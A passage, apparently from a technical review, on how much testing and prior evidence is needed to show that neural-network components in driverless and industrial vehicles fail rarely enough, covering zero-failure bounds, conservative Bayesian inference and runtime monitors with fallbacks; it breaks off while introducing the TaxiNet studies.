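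The 275 million miles would only show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. RAND estimates that showing a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, a difference just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy is small at 44 deaths, but after a single fatal crash the normal approximation gives an upper limit of 2.6 expected crashes instead of the correct 4.7, and after no fatal crashes it gives zero.

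The human average can also be the wrong benchmark. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list, Koopman (2025) objects to comparing self-driving cars that drive in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. He adds that a good average can hide concentrations of risk that the public would not accept.

### What the bound assumes

The zero-failure bound holds if the system stays the same, the tests are independent, the encounters represent real use, and the operator records each result correctly. Machine learning makes all four assumptions harder to justify.

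Developers usually update driverless cars during road testing. Retraining a network can change its answer to any input, so strictly speaking the count of clean encounters should restart at zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a conventional safety subsystem may keep the overall failure rate low and stable while the learned part changes, which would support assuming a constant rate. However, a retrained network makes different errors for the subsystem to handle, and they acknowledge that this weakens the argument. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a version passes by chance. If a developer tests 20 retrained versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

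The surroundings also have to stay the same. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) gives frost and dimmer light as examples of changes that could degrade a component enough to cause an accident. The paper extends AMLAS, an established process for building safety arguments about machine learning, with a separate argument that performance will hold up under such changes.

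Tests that resemble one another may not be independent. The 30,000 encounters might involve the same 20 workers wearing the same jackets and crossing the same yard. If they cover only 300 distinct situations, and the detector always responds the same way in a given situation, they support an upper limit of 10⁻² on the failure rate rather than 10⁻⁴.

Extra tests do not correct an unrepresentative sample either. In the earlier example, a tenth of encounters happen after dark, when the detector misses one person in 11 instead of one in 1,000. If only one test encounter in 100 is after dark, the measured miss rate will settle at about 0.2 percent instead of the true 1 percent. More tests in the same proportions would only make the wrong figure look more precise.

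Goldman and Tsotsos express the problem as a formula. For a sample of n images out of N possible ones, the expected squared error in the measured accuracy is

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ².

Here σ² is the variance of accuracy across all images, and ρ is the correlation between whether an image enters the sample and whether the network gets it right. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero. Without random selection, the worst-case error does not shrink as n grows, as long as the sample is less than half of all possible images. Goldman and Tsotsos mention a non-random sample of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

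They also calculate that, with a correlation of 0.1, a test set would have to contain half of all possible images to be accurate to within five percentage points. This overstates the problem, because by their own bound on ρ, a correlation of 0.1 is possible only if the test set contains at least about 1 percent of all possible images, which no test set does. A small test set can be accurate if its makers chose images with almost no regard to difficulty, but nobody can tell from the images whether they did.

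Weighting can correct an imbalance the operator knows about. If site records show that a tenth of encounters happen after dark, the operator can count each dark test encounter ten times and get roughly the right average. Weighting doesn't correct bias within the dark encounters or account for conditions missing from the test.

Finally, the test needs correct labels. If the people who label the images overlook the same crouching figure as the detector, the test counts a miss as a success. A labelling error rate of one in 1,000 encounters is ten times the failure rate the site operator wants to rule out. Records from normal operation may be even less reliable. If the vehicle logs an encounter only when its detector reports a person, the log omits everyone the detector missed.

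### Staged encounters, simulation and rare-event sampling

The operator can avoid most of the 3 million hours by staging encounters. If a dummy or a test worker moves into the vehicle's path every two minutes, 30,000 encounters take 1,000 hours. However, the result applies only to the encounters the operator chose to stage. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that people may pose when they know they are being photographed. Similarly, a test worker who expects the vehicle may stand upright and in plain view. Staging mostly difficult cases would bias the estimated failure rate upwards. Recording encounters on working sites and re-creating a random sample of them is more defensible, although this still omits whatever the recordings did not capture.

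Simulation is faster still. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, about 36 times the distance in RAND's zero-fatality calculation. These miles would settle the matter if they counted like real ones. But a simulation may fail to reproduce some real misses, so that

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + rate of real misses that the simulation does not reproduce.

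Only real encounters can measure the last term. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 of them, each paired with a simulated one, which is the testing that simulation was supposed to replace. Otherwise, the operator has to argue on other grounds that the simulation is accurate. Dong and colleagues consider simulation necessary but require developers to justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios and validate it with some real-world testing.

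Rare-event sampling concentrates tests where failures are most likely. Suppose all the detector's misses come from the 1 percent of encounters in which a person is crouching in dark clothing. If 299 staged encounters of this kind produce no misses, they support a miss rate below one in 100 for such encounters, and therefore below 10⁻⁴ overall. But this assumes that the other 99 percent of encounters produce no misses, and confirming that they contribute less than 10⁻⁴ to the overall rate would take about 30,000 more tests.

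Dong and colleagues use a computational version called multilevel splitting. A program generates random variations of an image and keeps the 10% that come closest to producing a wrong answer. It generates new variations from those and repeats the process until some fail. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives an estimate of the probability of failure. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about six stages, so with 1,000 variations per stage the network has to process about 6,000 images instead of more than a million. However, the search relies on near misses to find failures. If the network fails abruptly in a small region surrounded by confident, correct answers, the search may miss that region, and the estimate will be too low.

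### The Reliability Assessment Model

An ordinary test checks single images. Dong and colleagues also test the surroundings of each image and weight the results by how often such inputs occur. Their Reliability Assessment Model estimates the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. They demonstrate it on an artificial problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes. It has four steps:

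1. Divide the input space into cells small enough for every point in a cell to have the same correct label. The closest two data points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the cells are 0.004 wide, and there are 62,500 of them.
2. Estimate the probability that an input falls in each cell. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a smooth bump over each recorded input and adding up the bumps. It assumes that the recorded inputs represent real use.
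3. Estimate the error rate within each cell by running the network on random points there. The correct label comes from the recorded points in the cell. If these have conflicting labels, the model assumes an error rate of 100 percent. If the cell is empty, the model uses the label that the network itself gives most often.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability of use and add up the results: λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ. The uncertainties of the individual estimates then give an upper bound on λ.

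With equal weights, the average error rate is 0.30 percent. Weighting by use raises it to about 0.49 percent, because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. The published upper bound, at 97.5 percent confidence, is barely higher, at 0.4899 percent. The paper's formula gives this bound only if the values listed as variances are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.88 percent.

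The estimates are also suspiciously low. The network got 1.8 percent of the test points wrong, nearly four times the weighted estimate. On another artificial dataset, with sparser data, the test error was 8 percent and the estimate 0.83 percent. If the data represent real use, as the model assumes, the test error should estimate the same probability. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the networks' robustness, their ability to give the same answer when an input changes slightly, but the empty cells are a likely cause. If a network gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the model uses that answer as the label and counts no errors. Dong and colleagues concede that labelling cells this way is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions. This is dangerous in a safety case because it can make the network look more reliable than it is.

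Images have far too many dimensions for a complete set of cells. Each image from the underwater vehicle consists of 196,608 numbers, so splitting the range of each number in two would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image into eight numbers, and estimate the probability of use from these. They then take a limited random sample of recorded images and test small changes to the pixels of each. The result covers only the surroundings of recorded images. The upper bound accounts for the random choice of images but treats the uncertainty in the images' weights and local error rates as negligible.

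They applied this version to handwritten digits, small photographs of ten kinds of object, the simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. For ordinary networks trained on the digits and photographs, the unweighted local error rates were higher than the test errors of 2.35 and 8.54 percent. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, lowered the estimated failure rate in the first three cases. On the ground vehicle, it cut mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. The estimates settled as the samples grew, but they would also settle if the assumptions were wrong. The model is useful to a safety case mainly because it makes seven assumptions explicit, and a reviewer can challenge each of them.

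### Generalisation bounds and Hoeffding's inequality

Generalisation bounds start from a network's errors on its training data. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using them in hazard analysis. In a typical bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in a class H satisfies

true error(h) ≤ training error(h) + f(H, D, δ),

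where D is the training data. The term f allows for the possibility that the model has merely memorised its examples, and it grows with the number and variety of models that training could have produced.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version. If n independent results all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their true mean exceeds the measured mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). For a choice among M possible models, this leads to

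f = √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With a million training images, f is about 3.3, so the bound allows an error rate of 330 percent, which is useless. Kaindl and Kramer note that classical bounds fail for deep networks because of this large capacity. As of 2020, newer bounds were still orders of magnitude above the measured error, but they ranked models in roughly the right order. Kaindl and Kramer suggest using them to choose between candidate models. They also suggest adding training data, including unusual cases, until the bound is low enough, but acknowledge that this may break the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution.

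A separate test set removes the ln M term because developers have chosen the model before using that set. Hoeffding's inequality still requires ln(1/(1 − c)) / 2t² tests. The table compares this number with the number required by the zero-failure test. It assumes the best case for Hoeffding, in which the network makes no errors and t can equal the limit.

| Limit | Confidence | Zero-failure test | Hoeffding's inequality |
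|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 95% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 95% | about 30,000 | about 150 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | about 4.6 billion | about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more tests because it has to hold for any results between 0 and 1, including results that vary much more than rare failures do.

### A proposed certificate for a rate of 10⁻⁹

The last row of the table comes from *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and a range of input variations, and that the developer show statistically that the system complies. Separating these tasks is sensible because the first is a value judgment. Levy and Perl's example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. For 99 percent confidence, they recommend calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality but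 do not give the number, which is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests. At a million tests a second, these would take about 73,000 years, while the zero-failure test would take 77 minutes. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, but it requires 500 million times as many tests as the zero-failure test, which makes their certificate unobtainable.

The tool behind the proposal needs far fewer tests because it makes stronger assumptions. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) adds small random changes to an image and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. It fits a normal distribution to these values and uses the fit to calculate how often the confidence would cross a threshold. In a normal distribution, a value exceeded with probability 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations above the mean, but a sample of a few thousand variations will rarely contain one beyond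 four. A test of fit on such a sample therefore cannot check whether the distribution is still normal at six.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error when the tool averages its scores over several images. Levy and colleagues used 100 images for each of ten classes and accepted an error of 5 percentage points, which is 50 million times the proposed limit. They also estimated the range of possible scores from the spread of the scores they observed, which tightens the bound but makes it also depend on the scores being normally distributed. The robustness scores ranged from 99.52 percent for cats and ships to 99.91 percent for aeroplanes. But the tool only tests variations of images that the network already classifies correctly, so the scores don't reflect the 6.3 percent of test images that this network got wrong.

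Levy and Perl defend the method with comparisons in which it came within 1 percent of the exact result for networks of about 300 neurons. A margin of one percentage point, though small for most purposes, is ten million times the limit they want to certify. Their braking example contains no measured results, and its limit is per hour while the tool's estimate is per altered image, so the two can't be compared directly. If the camera took ten images a second and any wrong answer counted as a failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour would mean about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image, and even the zero-failure test would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ images. A developer could produce that many only by using a computer to alter existing images, and the resulting bound would cover only those kinds of change to those starting images.

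## Combining tests with earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound ignores what the operator already knows about the site vehicle's detector from simulation results, records of the development process and experience with earlier detectors. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results and may reduce the number of clean encounters needed below the 30,000 that the bound requires, but the reduction can be unjustified.

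### Why an ordinary prior is risky

A Bayesian assessor represents their beliefs about the unknown failure rate, X, as a probability distribution. The distribution before testing is the prior. After testing, the assessor applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying the prior probability of each possible rate by the probability that a system with that rate would produce the observed results. Rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the posterior distribution, from which the assessor can calculate the probability that X is below the limit.

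A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of rates. Nobody knows that much, so assessors often use a mathematically convenient curve. This does little harm when a test produces many failures, because the data then outweigh the curve. Zhao and colleagues warn that with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has justified. Even two standard priors meant to express ignorance give different results. For the site vehicle's limit of 10⁻⁴, a uniform prior requires about 30,000 clean encounters and the Jeffreys prior about 19,000.

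The number of tests needed can depend heavily on which prior represents the assessor's initial belief. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an assessor who is 75 percent confident that a protection system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and who wants to show with 95 percent confidence that it fails on at most one in 10,000. If the prior is a beta distribution, a common choice, about 1,200 tests without a failure are enough. Another prior that fits the same initial belief requires about 20,500. The beta distribution spreads much of the assessor's remaining doubt over high failure rates, which a short test soon rules out. A sceptic could put all of that doubt just above one in 10,000, where it takes many more tests to remove.

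### Partial beliefs and the worst case

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011 for conventional software, requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend. Zhao and colleagues use two:

P(X ≤ ε) = θ and P(X ≥ p_l) = 1.

The engineering goal, ε, is a lower rate than the limit p that the assessor has to demonstrate. The prior confidence, θ, is how confident the assessor is before the test that the system meets this goal. No system of this kind could have a rate below the floor, p_l. Zhao and colleagues set the floor for a car at 10⁻¹⁵ fatalities per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail however good the software is.

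Infinitely many priors satisfy these two conditions. CBI finds the one that gives the least confidence in the limit. If p is greater than ε, Zhao and colleagues prove that the confidence after k failures in n trials is at least

θL(x₁) / [θL(x₁) + (1 − θ)L(x₂)], where L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

L(x) is the probability of the observed results if the failure rate is x. The worst-case prior contains only two rates. It assigns probability θ to x₁, whichever rate between the floor and the goal makes the results least likely, and the remaining probability to x₂, whichever rate above the limit makes them most likely.

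When there are no failures, x₁ equals ε and x₂ is practically p. The good system only just meets its goal and the bad one only just misses the limit, so the two are as hard to tell apart as the assessor's beliefs allow. Setting the confidence equal to c gives

((1 − ε) / (1 − p))ⁿ = (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ),

and for small rates

n ≈ ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a driverless car that must be shown, with 95 percent confidence, to match the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. They set the goal 100 times stricter than that rate. The car needs 69 million miles without a fatality if θ is 0.9, where the logarithm is 0.747, and 476 million if θ is 0.1, where it is 5.14. CBI requires fewer miles than RAND's figure of 275 million only if θ is above about one half.

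The site vehicle's detector has a limit of 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter. With a goal of 10⁻⁵, the formula gives these numbers for 95 percent confidence:

| Confidence before testing that the detector meets the goal | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 57,000 |
| 50% | about 33,000 |
| 80% | about 17,000 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

Raising an assessor's confidence before testing from 80 to 90 percent halves the amount of testing required, and an assessor who starts at 95 percent needs no further testing. Even 8,300 encounters would take ten vehicles more than 40 years of normal work, although staged encounters could shorten this.

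### What a failure does to the calculation

Earlier versions of CBI assumed that the test would produce no failures. That assumption suits a nuclear protection system, where any failure is serious enough to stop the test, but not a fleet of cars that will eventually kill someone. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculated how many miles the cars would need after one fatality and after 43. The table's rate of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ is 20 percent below the human rate, and cars with that rate would cause about 43 deaths over RAND's 5 billion miles.

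| Method, at 95% confidence | One fatality, rate at most 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 43 fatalities, rate at most 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.24 billion miles | 4.97 billion miles |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.95 billion | 6.33 billion |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The classical figures are misleadingly low because they come from RAND's method, which shows only that cars with these observed rates are safer than human drivers. To support the stronger claim that the true rate is below the figure at the head of the column, an exact classical bound requires the same mileage as the uniform prior. CBI requires about 3 times that mileage after one death and 12 times after 43 deaths.

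CBI requires so many miles here because a failure moves the least favourable x₁ from the goal to the floor. A car that kills once in 10¹⁵ miles would almost certainly not have killed anyone yet, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. The assessor's 90 percent confidence that the car is safe could rest entirely on its being nearly perfect, which the death all but rules out. Each fatality therefore adds about ln(p/p_l)/p miles, which accounts for 3.7 billion of the 3.88 billion miles in the table. For the original claim of matching human drivers, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

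The floor has no effect on a test without failures, but after a failure it strongly affects how much more testing is required. Raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would reduce the required distance from 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. Nobody can measure either value, and a developer who has just had a failure benefits from choosing the higher one. For the site vehicle with θ at 0.9, one miss would raise the required number of encounters from 8,300 to about 54,000 with a floor of 10⁻⁶, or about 100,000 with a floor of 10⁻⁸. The classical test that allows one miss needs only 47,000, so the strong prior would no longer reduce the amount of testing.

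Without a floor on the failure rate, a single failure can remove all confidence in the software. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows this for an assessor who divides the possible failure rates into ranges, gives each range a probability, and wants to know how likely the software is to handle its next m demands correctly. If there are only two ranges and the software has ever failed, the assessor can guarantee only a probability of zero. This is because the worst-case prior puts the lower range's probability at a failure rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out, and the upper range's probability close to a failure rate of one. To guarantee more than zero, the assessor needs at least three ranges, with evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

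Salako and Muhammad also measured how much more testing is needed when an assessor states only partial beliefs. They took a uniform prior, kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges, and required a 99 percent chance that the software would handle the next 46 demands. This takes 4,602 demands without a failure under the full prior, and 46,861 in one of their examples with the three ranges. After nine failures, the totals are 46,239 and 245,460, so the ratio falls from about ten to about five. The gap closes as the assessor adds ranges, but the assessor then has more beliefs to justify.

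### Two things CBI cannot provide

CBI gives no confidence in any bound stricter than the goal ε. If ε is 10⁻⁵, even a billion encounters without a miss would not support the claim that the miss rate is at most 9 × 10⁻⁶, because all of the assessor's confidence may lie at exactly 10⁻⁵. To support a stricter bound, the assessor needs evidence for a further belief about lower rates.

No single prior is conservative for every question, either. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst case for one question to answer another leads to optimism. Suppose the site vehicle's detector has completed 1,000 clean encounters, and the assessor's prior confidence that it meets the goal of 10⁻⁵ is θ = 0.9. The worst-case prior for the expected miss rate puts the remaining 10 percent of belief at a rate of about 10⁻³. If the assessor reuses this prior to calculate confidence in the limit of 10⁻⁴, the result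 is 96 percent and the detector appears to pass. The correct worst case for that question puts the 10 percent just above 10⁻⁴ and gives 91 percent. Both priors fit the assessor's beliefs. A miss rate of 10⁻³ raises the expected rate more, but the clean encounters are also stronger evidence against it, so reusing the first prior overstates confidence in the limit.

### Logs that omit the type of failure

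Some failure records show that the component was wrong but not which type of error it made. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine how this omission affects a CBI claim. Their example is a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. A needless intervention is a false positive, and allowing a dangerous movement is a false negative. Before testing, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the two error rates total at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision.

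The missing detail makes no difference as long as the monitor makes no mistakes. After one mistake, however, the result depends on both the log and the assessor's beliefs about the floor:

- If the log omits the type of mistake, a finite number of further clean decisions restores 95 percent confidence.
- If the log gives the type and the assessor has a separate floor for each error rate, recovery is possible but can take much longer. After an initial run of about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions, it takes about 10¹³ more, roughly 1,000 times as many as with the less detailed log.
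- If the log gives the type but the assessor has a floor only for the total error rate, confidence falls to zero and no amount of further testing restores it.

Confidence collapses completely because the assessor has not ruled out a monitor that sometimes intervenes needlessly but never misses a danger. A floor on the total is compatible with such a monitor. If all of the assessor's confidence lies in that possibility, one missed danger disproves it and leaves only the belief that the monitor is too unreliable. A log that records just "one failure" does not show whether the monitor missed a danger, so the less detailed log supports the more optimistic claim.

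The guarantee that CBI is conservative still holds, because it applies only to the evidence in the calculation. When a log doesn't record failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between false positives and false negatives, then using the lowest result. Two failures of unknown type give three cases to check.

The factor of 1,000 arises when the claimed bound is barely above the engineering goal. For a bound 100 times the goal, however, an assessor with separate floors would need about 1.5 billion further decisions whether or not the log identifies the mistake. The collapse to zero also depends on expecting a neural network never to miss a danger, which hardly anyone does. Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. This is good evidence for a floor above zero, but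 the calculation also needs a specific value, such as 10⁻¹⁵, which the evaluation doesn't establish.

Recording the type is difficult. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, analysts cannot tell from the log whether there would have been one without braking. They have to reconstruct what would have happened from earlier sensor data, using a model of how other road users would have behaved. Salako and Muhammad's calculation does not account for errors in these reconstructions.

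### Correlated tests

The calculations so far assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao relax this assumption with a model whose two unknowns are the overall probability of failure and the probability of failure immediately after another failure. The tests are independent if the two probabilities are equal, and failures cluster if the second is higher. The assessor states how confident they are that failures cluster, and CBI again gives the worst case.

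Even slight doubt that misses are independent can make a long clean run lower confidence instead of raising it. Suppose the site vehicle's assessor sets θ at 0.9 with a goal of 10⁻⁵ and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that misses cluster. Confidence that the miss rate is within the 10⁻⁴ limit rises to about 98 percent after 45,000 clean encounters, then falls below 95 percent after about 155,000 and below 1 percent after a million.

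In the worst case, that 1 percent belongs to a detector whose miss rate is just above the limit and whose results are perfectly correlated, so it passes either every test or none. Such a detector has a 99.99 percent chance of a clean run of any length, while a detector that just meets its goal has only about one chance in 22,000 of completing a million encounters without a miss. A longer clean run therefore favours the correlated detector more strongly over the one that just meets its goal. A real test can behave this way if the test rig presents only easy cases or the log omits the people the detector missed.

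The reversal comes partly from CBI's pessimism. A million clean encounters might also mean that the detector is much better than its goal, but the worst-case prior gives that possibility no weight. If the assessor has some confidence that the system has no faults, further clean tests never reduce confidence in the limit. Salako and Zhao consider this a reasonable belief about a simple nuclear protection system, but not about driving software that relies on machine learning.

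A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a claim, even before confidence starts to fall. In one example, 100,000 independent tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99 percent confidence. If the assessor sees a 0.35 percent chance that failures cluster, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

A few failures among the passes can help support a safety claim, because mixed results rule out the most pessimistic explanation, that test results are perfectly correlated. In Salako and Zhao's driving examples, confidence can then approach 100 percent, although this takes far more miles. But if the assessor initially suspects clustering at least as strongly as they believe the goal is met, a few isolated failures leave them with no confidence in the goal, however long the test continues. An assessor should therefore check before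 testing whether any result could support the claim.

### Can an assessor justify θ for a neural network?

For a clean and independent test, the result depends mainly on θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out to be good enough after long use. This works only if someone knows how good those systems were. To be 95 percent confident that at least nine in ten comparable detectors meet a goal of 10⁻⁵, an assessor would need 29 detectors that all met it. Showing this takes about 300,000 clean encounters for one detector, or 8.7 million for all 29. With the resulting θ of 0.9, the site operator would need about 22,000 fewer clean encounters. Records from years of service might supply the data for a mature product, but for a newly trained network there may be no similar systems with such records.

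Simulation is more practical. About 300,000 clean simulated encounters would support the goal if the simulator were accurate, so θ would mostly express confidence in the simulator. Real encounters would then test that confidence. The assessor still has to justify setting it at 90 percent instead of 80, which lowers the number of clean encounters the vehicle needs from 17,000 to 8,300.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, try to derive both values from formal verification. A verification tool can prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a small region around a known input. In their example, the inputs lie along a line and are all equally likely, so the share of the line outside the verified regions is an upper bound on the error rate and serves as ε. θ is the assessor's confidence in the assumptions, which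 include that the verification tool is faultless and that all inputs in a region have the same correct label.

This approach fails for images because they have too many dimensions. Each image from the underwater vehicle contains 196,608 numbers, and a region covering a tenth of each number's range would fill only 10⁻¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ of the space of possible images. If all images were equally likely, as in the one-dimensional example, ε would be practically 1. Real images occupy a tiny part of that space, but using this fact to calculate a useful ε would require the operational profile, which developers never know in full. Justifying θ rigorously is an acknowledged open challenge for the framework.

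They also suggest that good development might justify some confidence that a network has reached the lowest error rate possible for its task, citing research on finding the best possible fit during training. But a network that fits its training data perfectly can still be wrong about new inputs, so this research gives little support for a particular θ.

In road tests, human drivers take over from the automated system less often as the technology improves. Zhao and colleagues think this trend in takeovers, called disengagements, might also help set a prior, but they do not treat it as direct evidence of safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger. They may also become less alert as the system improves, which would reduce disengagements without making the car safer. Forecasts based on the trend would need to have proved accurate at the high confidence levels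 the argument uses, and researchers have rarely checked this.

The remaining option is expert judgment. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal elicitation, in which experts review the evidence and state how surprised they would be by various outcomes. They accept that the evidence may not determine a single correct value and advise repeating the calculation with every defensible one. The assessor can also work backwards from the required confidence to the initial confidence needed to reach it. After 15,000 clean encounters, the site vehicle's claim holds at 95 percent confidence for anyone who began with at least 83 percent confidence in the goal. A reviewer can dispute that 83 percent figure more easily than a prior whose shape was chosen for convenience.

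An assessor would find it hard to defend 83 percent confidence that a neural network alone meets such a strict goal. Zhao and colleagues expect strong priors to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The prior would then apply to the whole vehicle, and the assessor would also have to show that the subsystem acts when the network fails.

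## Relying on monitors, fallbacks and redundancy

A vehicle whose neural network misses one person in 100 can still be safe if something else stops the vehicle whenever the network is wrong. Engineers usually combine a monitor, which checks the network's output and can reject it, with a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour such as a controlled stop. The safety case then has to show that both work in the situations where the network fails, which may be unusually hard for them too.

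### From camera image to safe stop

Salako and Muhammad describe this arrangement for a self-driving car, where engineers call it doer/checker/fallback. On the site vehicle, it could work as follows:

1. The doer, which contains the neural network, finds people and obstacles in the camera images and proposes a path and a speed.
2. The checker tests the proposal against a safety rule, for instance that the vehicle can stop before it reaches the nearest object. It measures the distance with its own laser scanner.
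3. A selector passes the proposal on to the motor and steering if the checker approves it. If the checker rejects the proposal or does not answer in time, the selector switches to the fallback.
4. The fallback applies the brakes and keeps the vehicle still until the path is clear.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes restricting a learned controller with a monitor as separating capability from authority. The controller provides the capability, but its commands take effect only while the monitor's conditions hold.

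Without a checker, the safety case has to show that the network detects people often enough, which could take 30,000 encounters without a failure. With a checker, it can rest mainly on three other claims: the checker rejects dangerous proposals in time, the fallback reaches a safe state from wherever it takes over, and no fault in the doer can block the checker or the fallback. These claims are easier to support because the checker's task is simpler. It only has to determine whether anything solid is within stopping distance, which engineers can specify completely, whereas the doer has to recognise a person, predict where they will go and plan a route around them.

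Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, accept that a monitor needs more assurance than the network it checks. They therefore keep machine learning out of monitors, which they call guards, and out of recovery actions. Their template combines three kinds of guard. The first checks the environment; for example, a light sensor keeps a drone on the ground in the dark. The second checks the network for signs that its answers are unstable, and the third checks the system's behaviour, such as its speed.

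A simple enough checker may not always exist. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They often can when the fault is a bad steering command. Detecting an overlooked person is harder, because the checker needs its own way of sensing people. If it takes its list of obstacles from the doer's network, it will approve a path through anyone the network missed.

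### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes three parts: an unverified complex controller, a verified backup controller that continuously computes a safe response, and a verified monitor that switches between them. The backup can perform much worse than the main controller, as long as it is safe. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an early example. Its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised, while a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

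Designers define a recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always keep the system safe, and the monitor has to switch to the backup before the system leaves that region. Suppose the site vehicle travels at 3 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It covers 1.5 metres before braking and 1.5 metres while braking, so the monitor must switch when an obstacle is at least 3 metres away. If wet ground halves the deceleration, the distance rises to 4.5 metres, and a monitor set for dry ground would switch too late. Setting the distance at 10 metres would cover both cases but might keep stopping the vehicle on a crowded site.

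*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies this switching rule as the main difficulty in a Simplex design. Its solution is for a self-driving vehicle to compute, while driving, every position it could reach within a short time. The safety controller takes over if any of these positions overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance. Whenever the main controller proposes a command, the backup proposes a sequence of commands to follow it, meant to keep the system safe. The checker predicts the result of the command followed by the sequence. If the result is safe, the checker allows the command and stores the sequence. Otherwise, it carries out the sequence stored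 at the previous step, which it has already found to be safe. In simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The proof of safety depends instead on the checker and its model of how the aircraft move, so an error in that model would undermine the proof.

In 2017, the American standards body ASTM published F3269, a standard for such designs in unmanned aircraft. It covers "complex functions", which Cofer takes to include learned components. The aim was for the Federal Aviation Administration to accept the monitors and architecture as sufficient, so that developers could keep changing the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. This would be a considerable advantage for developers who often retrain a neural network, although the monitor would still have to catch each new version's errors.

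### What the TaxiNet studies found

Several groups have tested run-time assurance on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway or runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

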